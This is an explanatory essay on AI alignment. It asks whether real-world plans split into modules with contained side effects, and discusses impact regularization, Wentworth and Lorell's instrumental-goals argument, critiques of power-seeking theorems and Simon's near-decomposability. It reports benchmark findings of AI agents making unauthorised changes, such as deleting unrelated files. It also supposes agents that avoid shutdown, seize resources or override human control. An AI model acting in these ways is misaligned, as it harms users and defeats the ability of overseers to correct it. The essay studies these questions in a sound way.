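# Do real-world plans break into separate parts whose side effects stay contained?

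## The question and the terms it uses

In AI safety research, an impact measure is a number for how much an agent's actions change the world. Researchers want to use it to penalise or limit large changes. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room, for example, has no reason to avoid damaging the furniture. *Impact Regularization*, a reference page on the AI alignment discussion site LessWrong, describes such a case, in which the best policy is to sprint to the other side and make a huge mess on the way. Subtracting points for the mess would help if researchers could define in general what counts as mess.

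Victoria Krakovna, a researcher who works on side effects, explained the appeal of the approach on the podcast AXRP (2021). Human values are complicated and hard to specify, but a rough rule such as "low impact" might be easier to capture. An agent that followed the rule could fail to do what people wanted and still not turn the Earth into paperclips, as happens in a well-known thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. But the rule has also proved hard to write down, because somebody has to choose what to compare the changed world with and which differences to count.

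AI agents now cause side effects in ordinary work. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that write code and run commands on a computer, uses the term "harmful success" for runs in which the agent finishes the job but also does harm, such as deleting unrelated files. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counted unauthorised changes across 201 office tasks and 11 leading models. They occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal. The rate was highest when instructions were ambiguous, but it still averaged 8.4% on tasks with clear instructions and a hidden trap. Unauthorised changes were also more frequent when one piece of stored information depended on another or when the work ran across linked tools.

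Some writers on alignment have wondered whether anyone needs to design the impact penalty. Practical plans may already split into parts that have little effect on anything outside them, and these parts may be much the same whatever the final goal is. "Low impact" could then mean something like staying within those parts, and the definition would come from the structure of the world.

### Moving house

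When a family moves from one flat to another across town, their plan is a set of steps, partly in a fixed order, that they expect to end with them living in the new place. Hiring a van is a *subgoal*, meaning they want it only because it helps them reach a further goal. If a friend lent them a lorry, they would drop the van hire without regret. Hiring the van has subgoals of its own, such as finding the driving licence.

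Packing the books is a *module*, a part of a plan or system that people can work on or change while mostly ignoring the rest. Whoever packs the books doesn't need to know which company will supply the new flat's electricity, and can switch from boxes to suitcases without anyone else replanning. They can't ignore the rest completely, because the books and the beds have to fit in the same van.

A *side effect* is any change a step causes other than the one it was meant to cause. Packing leaves paper on the floor, and carrying the wardrobe down takes a strip of plaster off the stairwell. A side effect is *contained* if it stays inside the module or fades before it matters to anything outside. The paper is contained. The van delays a few drivers while it blocks the street, but that effect is more or less contained too. The damage to the plaster is not contained, because the neighbours also use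 the stairwell. If the driving licence gets sealed into a box of books, that effect is not contained either, because nobody can collect the van, even though the packing itself went well.

A subtask is *goal-independent* if it is the same for many different final goals. Getting a van, for example, is a subtask of both clearing a flat and starting a market stall. A limit on a subtask can also be goal-independent. "Don't damage the stairwell" suits nearly everyone in the building, including people who never move anything. A world could have many goal-independent subtasks but few goal-independent limits, or the reverse.

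A crude impact measure for the move would count the things in the building, apart from the family's own belongings, that end the day in a different condition. One stretch of plaster and one broken lamp would give a count of two. A designer must decide by hand whether the lamp should count as much as the plaster, and whether the empty flat counts as a change. With a natural measure, the answers would follow from the definition of the measure itself.

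### The 2023 question

On 1 December 2023 a LessWrong user who posts as tailcalled asked *Could there be "natural impact regularization" or "impact regularization by default"?* In statistics, regularization is a penalty that steers a search away from extreme solutions. The argument starts from a general-purpose search procedure that takes in a goal, looks for a plan, and calls itself again on each subgoal. The solutions have to fit together, so a solution to one subgoal is useless if it changes so much else that it spoils the others. The post's example was a Rubik's cube, where swapping a few pieces doesn't help if the swap leaves the rest scrambled. A capable search would therefore have to favour narrow solutions, even without an added penalty.

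For tailcalled, this weakened the worry that agents with almost any goal would gain from raw power, the kind that forces a lot of change. On the new argument, they would often gain more from precision, from being able to "push in a lot of information to effect narrow change". The post compared this to elegance in engineering, where a bloated tool feels wrong even when one has the resources for it, because it gets in the way of other decisions. A footnote added that any one agent has limited bandwidth, meaning that it can steer only so much at a time, and that blunt methods will sometimes use less of it.

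One answer is that plans break into separate parts because the world does. Molecules make up cells, cells make up organisms, and organisms make up countries. A change in one subsystem affects few of the others and may have no effect at the next level up. The immune system may destroy a cancerous cell before it affects the person, and a new mayor makes little difference to politics in neighbouring cities. A planner with a good model of such a world will have the same divisions in its model, so the options it considers for one subsystem will mostly not affect the others.

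The same answerer rejected the point about precision, with good reason. A plan that depends on precise influence fails as soon as one of its assumptions turns out false. An agent that expects surprises does better with more ways to act, so it has reason to gather more means than the narrow plan requires. Another answer argued that a sufficiently smart agent would be wary of large changes, because they put it in unfamiliar circumstances where its predictions get worse.

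The argument from search and the argument from the world's structure are worth keeping separate because they cover different side effects. Search rejects a solution only if it damages something the plan still needs. The 2023 post concedes that natural regularization would therefore not guarantee safety, since the agent could still make changes that don't interfere with its own function. The family's plan needs the driving licence, so search would reject a solution that lost it. But if the landlord has already returned the deposit, nothing in the plan protects the plaster. Under the argument from the world's structure, the neighbours would be spared whether or not the plan needs them, but only where effects fade with distance.

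The comments raised an extreme case of the gap, in which an agent might find it elegant to pave over the world because a paved world is easier to reason about. One commenter thought this would appeal only to a mind that cares about the state of the world at a single moment. The commenter's reason was that paving would leave permanent scars on the course of history, and a mind that cares about that whole course might find them harder to reason through in advance than the status quo. The exchange ended with a reply that the scars might not be a strong enough deterrent.

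### Containment and goal-independence

The conjecture makes two claims. The first, containment, is that the effects of a subtask stay local. The second, goal-independence, is that the same subtasks, or the same limits on them, serve many final goals. The 2023 post is mostly about containment. *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* (tailcalled, 2022) makes a fuller case for goal-independence. It starts from the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which every method of solving problems does equally well when averaged over all possible tasks. A program that does sums correctly gains on tests that reward right answers and loses just as much on tests that punish them. Real life contains far more tests of the first kind. On this view, general intelligence is possible because real problems share subtasks. These shared subtasks also produce instrumental convergence,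 the tendency of many different final goals to call for the same subgoals, such as money or working tools.

Logan Zoellner objected in the comments that factoring large numbers and winning at the board game Go have no subgoals in common, and that general methods work because the world is simple. tailcalled replied that people use quite different algorithms for the two, as the theory predicts, and that both still need a lot of computing power. That seems a fair defence of the theory, but it also shows that two goals may share little beyond a general resource such as computing power.

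The phrase "natural impact measure" comes from Algon's comment on John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), which argues that subgoals carry unstated limits against spoiling one another. After reading comments by tailcalled, Algon took the idea to depend on the world and plans being modular, so that one could change one part of the world without side effects reaching the rest. Algon tested this by splitting personal goals into subgoals, splitting those again, and checking whether the results seemed like natural abstractions, units that a wide variety of minds would arrive at. They did not, and Algon grew pessimistic. While writing the comment, however, Algon conceded that the examples were not much evidence and that the idea might be more likely to work than it had seemed.

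The concession was right, because the comment does not list the examples and one person's sense of what looks natural is weak evidence. The trial also bears on only part of the conjecture. A subgoal can be unique to one plan and still have only local effects, as getting a particular sofa out through a particular window might. The constraints on subtasks can also recur even when the subtasks do not. A defender of the essay hoped to find "roughly the same constraints" in many subgoals for many final goals. In the house move, such constraints would include leaving the stairwell intact and keeping documents where others can find them.

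A natural impact measure needs both claims to hold. Suppose that effects are contained, but that each goal divides the world into different modules. For the family, the stairwell wall lies outside every module. For a thief stripping the building of its copper pipes, opening that wall is a module, and the torn plaster stays within it. The same damage then counts as impact under the family's plan but not under the thief's. The measure therefore assigns the least impact to an agent whose goal requires the damage, which is the agent it was supposed to restrain.

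Subtasks could also be shared without their effects staying contained. Nearly every plan needs money, for example, but that doesn't limit how getting it affects other people. The family can work overtime or sell the neighbours' bicycles. The 2022 essay makes the same point about power, which it takes to include resources. People want AI systems that are good at acquiring power, but don't yet know how to direct it without unwanted side effects. If both claims held, the boundaries would be roughly the same for everyone and effects would seldom cross them, so counting the crossings might give a usable number.

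### Four questions for each case

Whether either claim is true depends on how actual plans and their surroundings are structured, so testing the claims requires concrete cases. The same four questions apply to each case.

1. Does the plan split? The books and the electricity contract separate easily. The date of the move does not, because the lease, the van and the new flat all hang on it.
2. Do the effects stay inside the part? An effect that harms nothing else in the plan may still reach people who have no place in it, so the answer has to cover the neighbours as well as the family.
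3. Do the parts serve other goals? If they do not, the limits on them still might.
4. What does the separation cost? Packing each room into its own boxes leaves some of them half empty and may mean a second trip with the van. If a plan's side effects stay small only because somebody keeps paying for it in this way, an agent in a hurry, or one that doesn't bear the damage, has a reason to stop paying.

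## A cake and a restaurant: the argument that subgoals limit their own side effects

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, published by John Wentworth and David Lorell in January 2025, defends in detail the idea that subgoals limit their own side effects. It starts with a person who wants to bake one chocolate cake and will never care about anything else. The cake is a final goal, and wanting it gives the baker no reason to look after the kitchen afterwards. The baker doesn't mind if eggs are smashed, milk is spilled, or the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done.

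Then the baker finds that there is no cocoa powder. Fetching some is a subgoal, and there will be no cake if the oven melts during the errand or the eggs break in the rush to the shop. So the errand has an unstated limit, which is that it shouldn't make the other steps much harder. This limit protects only what the cake needs, so it stops covering the oven once the cake is out and never covers a cyclist whom the baker nearly knocks over on the way.

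In the second example, the baker is a chef in a big restaurant whose only final goal is the restaurant's long-term success. Baking a cake for a customer is now a subgoal. The chef doesn't know what people will order tomorrow, so the chef has reason to spare any ingredient or tool that a future dish might need. Working with other cooks adds further limits, because they need to know where things are. After using some eggs, the chef should put the rest where the other cooks will look for them, or tell the cooks where the eggs are.

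Nearly every job in this kitchen needs clean plates, empty counter space and money. Writers on AI risk usually treat such instrumental convergence as a danger, and a chef who cared only about this one cake would grab all three at the start of the shift. But a chef who treats the cake as one subgoal among many will keep them available to colleagues, and will wipe down a counter when that is easy. Wentworth and Lorell think this behavior doesn't have to be added separately, because it is part of what having a subgoal means.

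So far the chef protects only people who work for the same restaurant, and the authors concede that the chef might happily ruin the day of a taxi driver in another city. To extend the argument to the taxi driver, they suppose that plates, counter space and money are the only significant shared needs in the restaurant. A chef who never interferes with those will then rarely interfere with anyone, whatever the others want. The same might hold for the whole world, with a longer list of shared needs. And if the policy no longer depends on what the chef ultimately wants, perhaps an AI needs no final goal at all. Even its top-level goals would be like subgoals. The authors hope that such an AI would be corrigible, meaning that it would accept correction and not obstruct those who direct it. They also expect it to behave predictably and make its activities easy to inspect, which a merely low-impact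 agent might not do.

The argument is a sketch with a plan for further research, which is to take a class of optimisation problems, break them into subproblems, write out the limits that each subproblem inherits, and see whether other classes give limits of the same form. Another suggestion is to train a system to work alongside many copies of itself. One early commenter suspected that Alexander Turner had already done much of the mathematics for attainable utility preservation, a penalty on side effects.

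### Where the argument needs containment and where it needs convergence

The cake example assumes that baking splits into steps, and it works smoothly because the steps are far apart. The shop is some streets away from the oven, so the side effects of shopping stay contained and the baker can easily follow the advice "don't make the other steps harder". If every movement in the shop changed the oven's temperature, the advice would still be sound, but the baker could follow it only by working out the whole bake before buying anything.

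The argument relies on convergence when the orders are unknown, because the chef can protect tomorrow's dishes without knowing them only if most dishes use pans, heat and clean surfaces. Extending the argument to the taxi driver requires a much stronger assumption. Everybody must need plates, counter space and money, and these must also be nearly everything that matters to anybody. A jar of sourdough starter is useless to everyone in the kitchen except the baker who has fed it for years. A colleague who throws it out to tidy up frees counter space for everyone but destroys something the baker values.

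The last step also depends on side effects staying contained, because harm can happen in ways that aren't on the list. A cook who fries mackerel next to the pastry chef's cooling meringues ruins them without taking any of the chef's plates or money.

One commenter pointed out that people can also destroy containment. In this account, planning is possible because a planner can deal with a few subgoals and ignore nearly everything else. That separation has to be maintained, because objects mostly influence what is near them and anyone can move an object. Positions are therefore "second-order" variables, which determine what influences what. The baker can treat cocoa as a separate errand only while the rest of the equipment works and is in its place, so a careful baker will preserve those conditions and positions in particular. The commenter added that further variables might govern the second-order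 ones.

That is probably the most useful addition anyone made to the proposal. It explains why moving the raw-chicken board next to the salad station is a serious change even though nothing has gone missing, because two jobs that used to be separate can now spoil each other. A crude count of changed objects would score that move the same as moving a stool. But cooking consists largely of moving things, such as putting the cake tin in the oven, so an agent has to single out the moves that join two modules. To do that, it must already know where the modules are. The commenter proposed modelling the second-order variables explicitly but gave no procedure for finding them.

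### Whose plans do the limits protect?

Max Harms, who told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the only safe design is an AI that defers entirely to its human operators, accepted part of the argument. He agreed that an agent has reason to keep its own subprocesses correctable, because pursuing money fails once it damages whatever the money was for. But he objected to extending the argument to everyone else. The other cooks already share a goal, and two agents who know they share a goal will coordinate and keep each other informed without any theory of subgoals. They have no such reason to inform outsiders.

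Harms also asked where the restaurant's owner was. It is no surprise that good limbs obey the body, Harms argued, since nobody would want one that didn't. The important question was whether an AI would still act like a limb once it was vastly more powerful than its supervisor. Harms predicted that an agent with only the shared subgoals would convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and questioned whether it would let anyone else spend money it held.

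Defenders of the proposal replied that Harms was thinking about agents, while the proposal was about goals and the recurring limits attached to them. An agent that kept to those limits might build batteries on a large scale, but only if this left other plans intact, and it would make the batteries easy for others to use.

Harms then restated the idea in terms that the authors' side fully accepted. Someone building a paperclip factory can protect the larger aim by checking each action against it, which requires having a larger aim. Or they can limit themselves to local, reversible changes and build the factory without thinking about the rest. The second kind of limit is attractive when many subgoals run in parallel, because checking every combination of actions soon becomes too much work.

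This clarifies the claim but doesn't explain why the agent would care about limiting its side effects. The baker spares the oven for the sake of the cake, and an agent with no cake to make would need some other reason. According to a further reply in defence of the paper, the central idea is for an agent to act as though others around it were working towards its own final goal. Designers would have to instil that habit somehow.

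Another commenter asked what an agent with only subgoals would be optimising for. One answer represented goals as points, with arrows to whatever they serve. In that picture, an agent without final goals has to have goals that form a loop, wanting A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A, like a video-game player who kills monsters to gain experience and wants experience to kill more monsters. Such a loop would give the agent something to do, but no reason to avoid harming anyone outside it.

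Even an agent with the right habit has to know whose plans count. One commenter recalled a camping trip on which a friend played loud dance music in the middle of the night. The others saw no harm because nobody else was within hundreds of metres, but the commenter thought of the squirrels and pigeons probably asleep in the trees. The commenter concluded that sharing needs with an agent helps its neighbours only if the agent already cares about them for some reason.

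Another commenter added that a chef's limits do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches, since nearly every cook wants clean counters, which are bad for them. The commenter still thought the proposal might let designers be much less precise about what an AI should care about, though they would have to say something about it. That seems about right, but it is a smaller claim than the original one. A natural measure was supposed to make it unnecessary to decide whose interests count, and somebody still has to decide to include the cooks and exclude the cockroaches.

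### Hard limits, prices and property

Harms's second worry applies even among those who count. He wrote that limits are usually "either brittle or crippling". A strict rule against irreversible actions would stop an agent from baking, because nobody can uncrack an egg. If the designers loosen the rule, a clever agent may find serious harms that the new wording allows. Harms would rather have an agent with a rough sense of how reversible its actions normally are, which stops and checks with somebody when a plan is less reversible than that. An agent that has only the shared limits doesn't necessarily have anyone to check with, and Harms guessed that a naive version would end up paralysed.

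The authors' side replied that hard limits had been only an illustration, and restated the idea in terms of a market, which another commenter had introduced. That commenter imagined a single AI that has too many decisions to optimise together, so it gives everything a price within its own planning, including iron ore and robot-hours. It then checks its decisions one by one for changes that would "make money". Some firms treat storage similarly, assigning 0.1% of a warehouse's upkeep to a couch that takes up 4 of its 4,000 square metres. The AI also prices side effects, for example through allowances to pollute the air. In the authors' version, many different final goals lead to the same way of dividing up "property rights", and a corrigible system respects that division.

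Prices deal well with paralysis, because the agent may crack the egg if the cake is worth it, but they do less to prevent evasion. The AI in the commenter's picture owns and understands everything, so it can invent a price whenever it notices a new side effect, and nobody has an interest in hiding one. That does not describe separate people with separate interests, and the theorems that connect prices to good allocations rest on assumptions that social networks, for example, violate. Someone replying in the same discussion argued that human society reacts to what an AI does in complex and chaotic ways, and that working out a price for "reputation damage" may be harder than avoiding the damage. They recommended a cautious default in such cases, with exceptions considered one at a time.

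Actual property law is some evidence for the paper's version of the argument. Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Property Law*, describes the field as a system that separates clusters of activities around a resource and treats them "in partial isolation of their context". Somebody walking past a parked car doesn't need to know who owns it or what the owner plans to do with it, because everyone has the same duty to leave it alone. That duty doesn't depend on anyone's goals and it works every day, so people with different aims clearly find such divisions useful. But courts and legislators created these divisions and keep revising them, and the isolation is only partial. Human law also can't show whether very different minds would arrive at the same divisions without anyone to enforce them.

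### Renovations, enemies and overwhelming strength

Limits that suit daily work can rule out a good plan. One commenter observed that restaurants sometimes close to add seats or replace equipment. A head chef who decides to renovate for the restaurant's long-term success makes every other cook's subgoals unreachable while they are on furlough. Progress towards a final goal can involve temporary setbacks, so an agent that never makes its colleagues' work harder may serve that goal badly.

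A defender could answer that even a renovating chef has reason to limit the damage. When Ivan Iricanin closed Ambar, a Balkan restaurant in Washington, for two months of renovation, he kept paying the staff so that they wouldn't leave for other jobs. Fantozzi, in *Here's how Street Guys Hospitality is hoping to reduce labor loss*, calls this an unusual decision. The same trade outlet reported that the chain Curry House had closed all nine of its restaurants in Southern California, and that employees found out when they arrived for work on a Monday. Two anecdotes can't prove much, but they fit the cake example. Iricanin would need his staff again in two months, while a chain that is closing for good won't need its staff at all.

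The argument is harder to apply when a plan involves enemies. One commenter thought that the whole argument fails in law enforcement and warfare. Another was doubtful, since someone fighting an adversary still has their own plans to protect and so should still avoid side effects. The first commenter replied that the world wars wrecked Europe and that an immune system stresses the body while it fights an infection. They added that a bomb releases a sudden burst of energy, which destroys the enemy's structures along with everything else nearby.

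An adversary also changes which behavior is sensible, because it will try to drain any resource it can reach. An agent facing one does better by being hard to predict, trusting slowly, and taking extra resources from elsewhere. For example, leaving the eggs where everybody can find them is normally considerate, but it stops being sensible if one of the cooks is stealing them.

A defender answered that AI systems could still do safety research on friendly terms, since few people would try to sabotage it. A critic replied that anyone who wants to use the research to govern will need police and defence, and so will face adversaries again. The objection doesn't apply to ordinary kitchen work, where there is usually no adversary. But researchers want impact measures mainly for AI systems that might come into conflict with people, and the argument fails for those systems.

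Great strength could have a similar effect without any hostility. One commenter wrote that the reasoning fails as soon as an agent has a decisive strategic advantage, because nobody else's goals can then constrain it. This isn't quite fair to the restaurant example, since the chef leaves plates for the others because the restaurant needs their dishes, and would do so even if they couldn't retaliate. The objection does work against the version without a final goal, because an agent that can run every kitchen by itself doesn't need other cooks to have plates and has no restaurant's success to care about.

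Another comment suggests that the subgoals in the original examples seem restrained because a higher goal tends to produce several subgoals at once, none important enough to override the others. If so, the restraint comes from a balance among competing subgoals and would disappear once one outweighed the rest.

### The sweater and the painting

In May 2026, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made a related argument about effects within a single mind. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he reports that he looked for a definition of manipulation that would hold up inside such an AI and found none. He classes Wentworth and Lorell's proposal with impact minimisation, on the thought that a low-impact agent would avoid changing a person's goals because doing so has unusually large effects. He objects that good advice also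 changes people's goals, and even a true fact can change what somebody tries to do, so measuring the size of an effect can't distinguish advice from manipulation.

A commenter who had seen a draft replied with an argument about how general intelligence might be built. Like tailcalled's 2023 post, it starts from a general problem-solver that hands each subproblem to another copy of itself. One copy could often do better at its own subproblem by hijacking another copy to help, but if the copies did this all the time, the whole system couldn't solve anything complicated. A working general intelligence must therefore contain some constraint that stops its parts from manipulating one another. The commenter guessed, more speculatively, that there is one natural way to do this, but called the argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it doesn't indicate what the constraint looks like.

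Byrnes answered with the example of a wet wool sweater. Somebody wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry it, but the only quick way is the dryer at full heat, which would shrink it. As Byrnes understood the argument, the part of the mind in charge of drying might then "solve" the conflict by deleting the wish to look nice. People don't do this, which he thinks is because the mind has no such separate parts. He compares thinking to looking at a large painting, where the eye sees one patch sharply at a time but the viewer interprets each patch in the light of the whole. In the same way, the wish to look nice stays at the back of the mind throughout and takes priority when there is a trade-off.

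The commenter replied that deleting the wish would not help to dry the sweater. The danger, in the commenter's view, was that drying would draw attention away from looking nice. People do get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for, the commenter argued, and they overlook inconsistencies between distant parts of a painting. Byrnes agreed that such lapses happen but thought that people learn to correct them, since a person who fails at the real goal notices and does better next time.

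None of these accounts gives the original proposal enough support. If Byrnes is right, subgoals behave well because the mind keeps checking them against the larger aim. In Harms's restatement, that method requires a final goal, so it doesn't support dropping one. If the commenter is right, there is a real constraint, but it protects parts of one mind from each other, and there is no evident reason it would also protect strangers. Learning from mistakes helps only when there is a next time. Ruining one sweater is an acceptable way to learn, but many side effects wouldn't be acceptable even once.

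Another participant proposed giving the planner for each subproblem a restricted vocabulary. A planner for a trip to the shop, for example, would have actions such as "turn left at the light" but could not express "brainwash myself to want only going to the store". This would contain the subproblem very effectively, but somebody or something has to choose the vocabulary.

### How much instrumental convergence the argument needs

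Everything beyond the single restaurant depends on instrumental convergence, and the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) that its defenders have not established it in a strong form. He separates three claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" is the claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So neither of the first two claims establishes the one after it.

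His main target is a set of theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues from 2021. They model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, and they define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. V\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction keeps the result from growing without bound as γ approaches 1.

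Turner and colleagues then compare states by the futures they leave open. If the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, the first state has at least as much power for "most" rewards. They check this by reassigning the rewards among the states in every permitted way and counting how often each state has more power. An agent that has shut down stays shut down, so shutdown leaves only one future open. Most assignments of rewards therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

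The first of Thorstad's three objections is that the theorems concern shutdown, while the step from there to seizing resources at other agents' expense is only a conjecture. Power in this sense is the ability to reach one's goals, which might include saving the whales.

The second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most rewards favour going there. Then either designers can solve the problem by telling AI systems about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states was not informative to begin with.

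Third, we can't learn much about what a particular agent will do by reassigning its rewards. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more reward assignments under which he would harm her, but it doesn't make him any more likely to do so.

The third objection depends on training that gives AI systems decent values. Thorstad supports this partly by asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a good answer is weak evidence about conduct during a long task, and leading models still made unauthorised changes in the office tasks of *Task Success Is Not Enough*. Dreamland is the more serious problem for a natural impact measure. If what holds for "most goals" depends on how finely the modeller divides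 up the states, then the modeller partly chooses what counts as a convergent subgoal.

The list of convergent subgoals is also in dispute. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rational agents need not preserve their goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has. This would be good news for Wentworth and Lorell, since an agent with no reason to guard its goals is easier to correct.

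Their proposal doesn't depend on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad grants the modest claim that things like money serve many goals. But the proposal does require the shared needs to make up so much of what people want that sparing them spares nearly everything, including sourdough starters. A defence of Goal Realization wouldn't show this, since it requires only that several such needs exist. Thorstad's reason for leaving the bank alone also raises a problem for the last step of the argument. He is restrained by things he values for their own sake, and an agent whose goals were all subgoals would value nothing in that way.

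## Rooms and kitchens: how surroundings keep tasks apart

The restaurant argument assumes that the jobs in a kitchen are mostly separate. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) gave "mostly separate" an exact meaning. He imagined a building that loses no heat to the outside. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, temperatures vary widely between cubicles. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is at almost one temperature.

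Simon calls such a system *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. One can test for this by making a table of how fast heat flows between every pair of cubicles, with cubicles in the same room listed next to each other. In a nearly decomposable system, the large numbers all fall into square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and the numbers outside the blocks are zero or very small.

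### Two rooms with two cubicles each

Suppose that room A contains cubicles A1 and A2, and room B contains B1 and B2. A1 backs onto B1 through the thick wall, and A2 backs onto B2. Every ten minutes, each cubicle moves a quarter of the way towards its roommate's temperature and a thousandth of the way towards the temperature behind the thick wall. For A1, the rule is

new A1 = A1 + 0.25 × (A2 − A1) + 0.001 × (B1 − A1)

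and the other three cubicles follow the same pattern. These are the temperatures in degrees:

| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 hour | 25.0 | 24.8 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| 1 day | 23.1 | 23.1 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 1 week | 18.5 | 18.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |

If room B starts ten degrees warmer throughout, room A will be only 0.06 degrees warmer after an hour than it would have been, but more than four degrees warmer after a week. So in the short run, each room's temperature hardly depends on the other's.

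If B1 and B2 swap their starting temperatures instead, room B's average temperature stays the same, and no cubicle in room A is ever off by more than 0.01 degrees. In the long run, rooms affect each other only through their averages. Once the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change.

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had already proved both results in general. A nearly decomposable system behaves roughly like a set of independent subsystems combined with a small system with one variable for each subsystem. *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes* restates the proof in terms of how quickly each difference dies out. Every ten minutes in the example, a difference between roommates halves, while a difference between rooms keeps 99.8% of its size. Most of the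 early changes therefore come from differences between roommates, and after a few hours only the difference between the rooms is left.

So side effects stay contained only for a limited time. Somebody heating room B for an afternoon meeting can ignore room A, but somebody storing wine in room A for a month has to consider room B. The two rooms keep all the heat between them and it eventually spreads evenly, so ten extra degrees in one room become five in each. In a building with a thousand rooms of the same size, they would become a hundredth of a degree in each, which nobody would notice. But spreading the heat protects the building only against isolated acts. If the occupants of all thousand rooms each heat their own room by ten degrees, the whole building gets ten degrees warmer. Similarly, a city's sewers can cope with frying fat from one restaurant but not from all of them.

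*Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (2020) gives a modern statement of the theorem. For any acceptable error, if the links between parts are weaker than some limit, totals alone are accurate enough after a certain time. But the limit may depend on every interaction inside the parts, so one can't judge a wall just by measuring how much heat leaks through it. If the partitions in the example were as thick as the wall, the same leak would connect A1 to B1 as strongly as to A2, and dividing the space into rooms would be meaningless.

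The theorem gives a planner some help in predicting side effects. *Stochastic Data Clustering* (2010) explains that Simon and Ando wanted to predict an economy's long-run equilibrium from short-run observations, and proved that the short run determines it. In practice, the planner would need sensitive instruments. After the first hour, room A is less than a tenth of a degree cooler than it would be with a perfect wall, which is too small a difference to detect with an ordinary thermometer.

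### How common such systems are

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems, but common in nature. He pictured a nearly empty world, in which most things are only weakly connected to most other things. A typical covalent bond, which holds atoms together in a molecule, takes 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole to break, while a hydrogen bond between molecules takes about 10. In a firm, most people deal with one superior and a few colleagues, so departments work rather like rooms.

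He also explained why, through a story about two watchmakers. The first assembles each watch in one go, and any interruption makes the unfinished watch fall apart. The second builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts. If a watch has 1,000 parts and there is a 1% chance of interruption as each part is added, the first watchmaker completes about 44 watches in a million attempts. The second completes nine in ten subassemblies, and the first takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Similarly, complex things that formed from stable parts would have had time to evolve, while others would not.

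The story explains well why durable parts exist. It is much weaker evidence that one can change a part without affecting the rest, because a watch made of well-made subassemblies still stops when someone removes the spring.

Simon himself raised the possibility that complex systems that don't divide into levels largely escape human observation, because nobody could remember or calculate enough to follow them. If so, the world might look more separable than it is. A planner who relied on that impression would notice the effects inside the parts it knew about but tend to miss those that crossed between them.

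### Levels and summaries

One forum answer to tailcalled's 2023 question said that the universe "naturally decomposes into a hierarchy of subsystems", which is a bolder version of Simon's view. Simon's results support the answer's example of a new mayor who hardly affects neighbouring cities, but only for a while. If the mayor stops all new building, people in the next city may notice nothing this year but pay higher rents in ten years' time. The policy would reach them through its average effect, whichever streets it affected. Simon's results don't support the answer's claim that an impact may vanish at the next level up, except in the sense that a large enough world dilutes it.

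The answerer's claim that a planner working on one subsystem will mostly leave the others alone seems right for a planner with a local job. But the answerer also noted that an agent with little direct influence can change a large environment only by finding something whose effects keep growing. An agent with large aims will therefore look for the rare connections that a local planner ignores.

John Wentworth, who co-wrote the restaurant argument, makes a related claim about information. *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) compares the world to the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Each player can lose information about the original message but can't recover any. The amount left can't fall below zero, so it eventually levels off, and from then on each player passes on almost all of it. Over a long enough line, any given piece of information is therefore either preserved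 almost perfectly or lost.

In a sealed box of gas, collisions soon make it impossible to predict where any molecule will be, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same. Information can also survive many imperfect copies. Suppose someone cuts two strings to match the length of an original, throws the original away, cuts two more to match each of the new ones, and so on. Every cut adds an error, but the average length of the latest batch remains about as accurate as a single copy of the original.

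Wentworth believes that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, containing what is relevant at a distance. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives two conditions for such a summary. The parts must be independent of each other once the summary is known, and each part alone must be enough to reveal the summary. Temperature meets both conditions for separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Simon's time span matters here too, because a room has no single temperature until the temperature has evened out across its cubicles.

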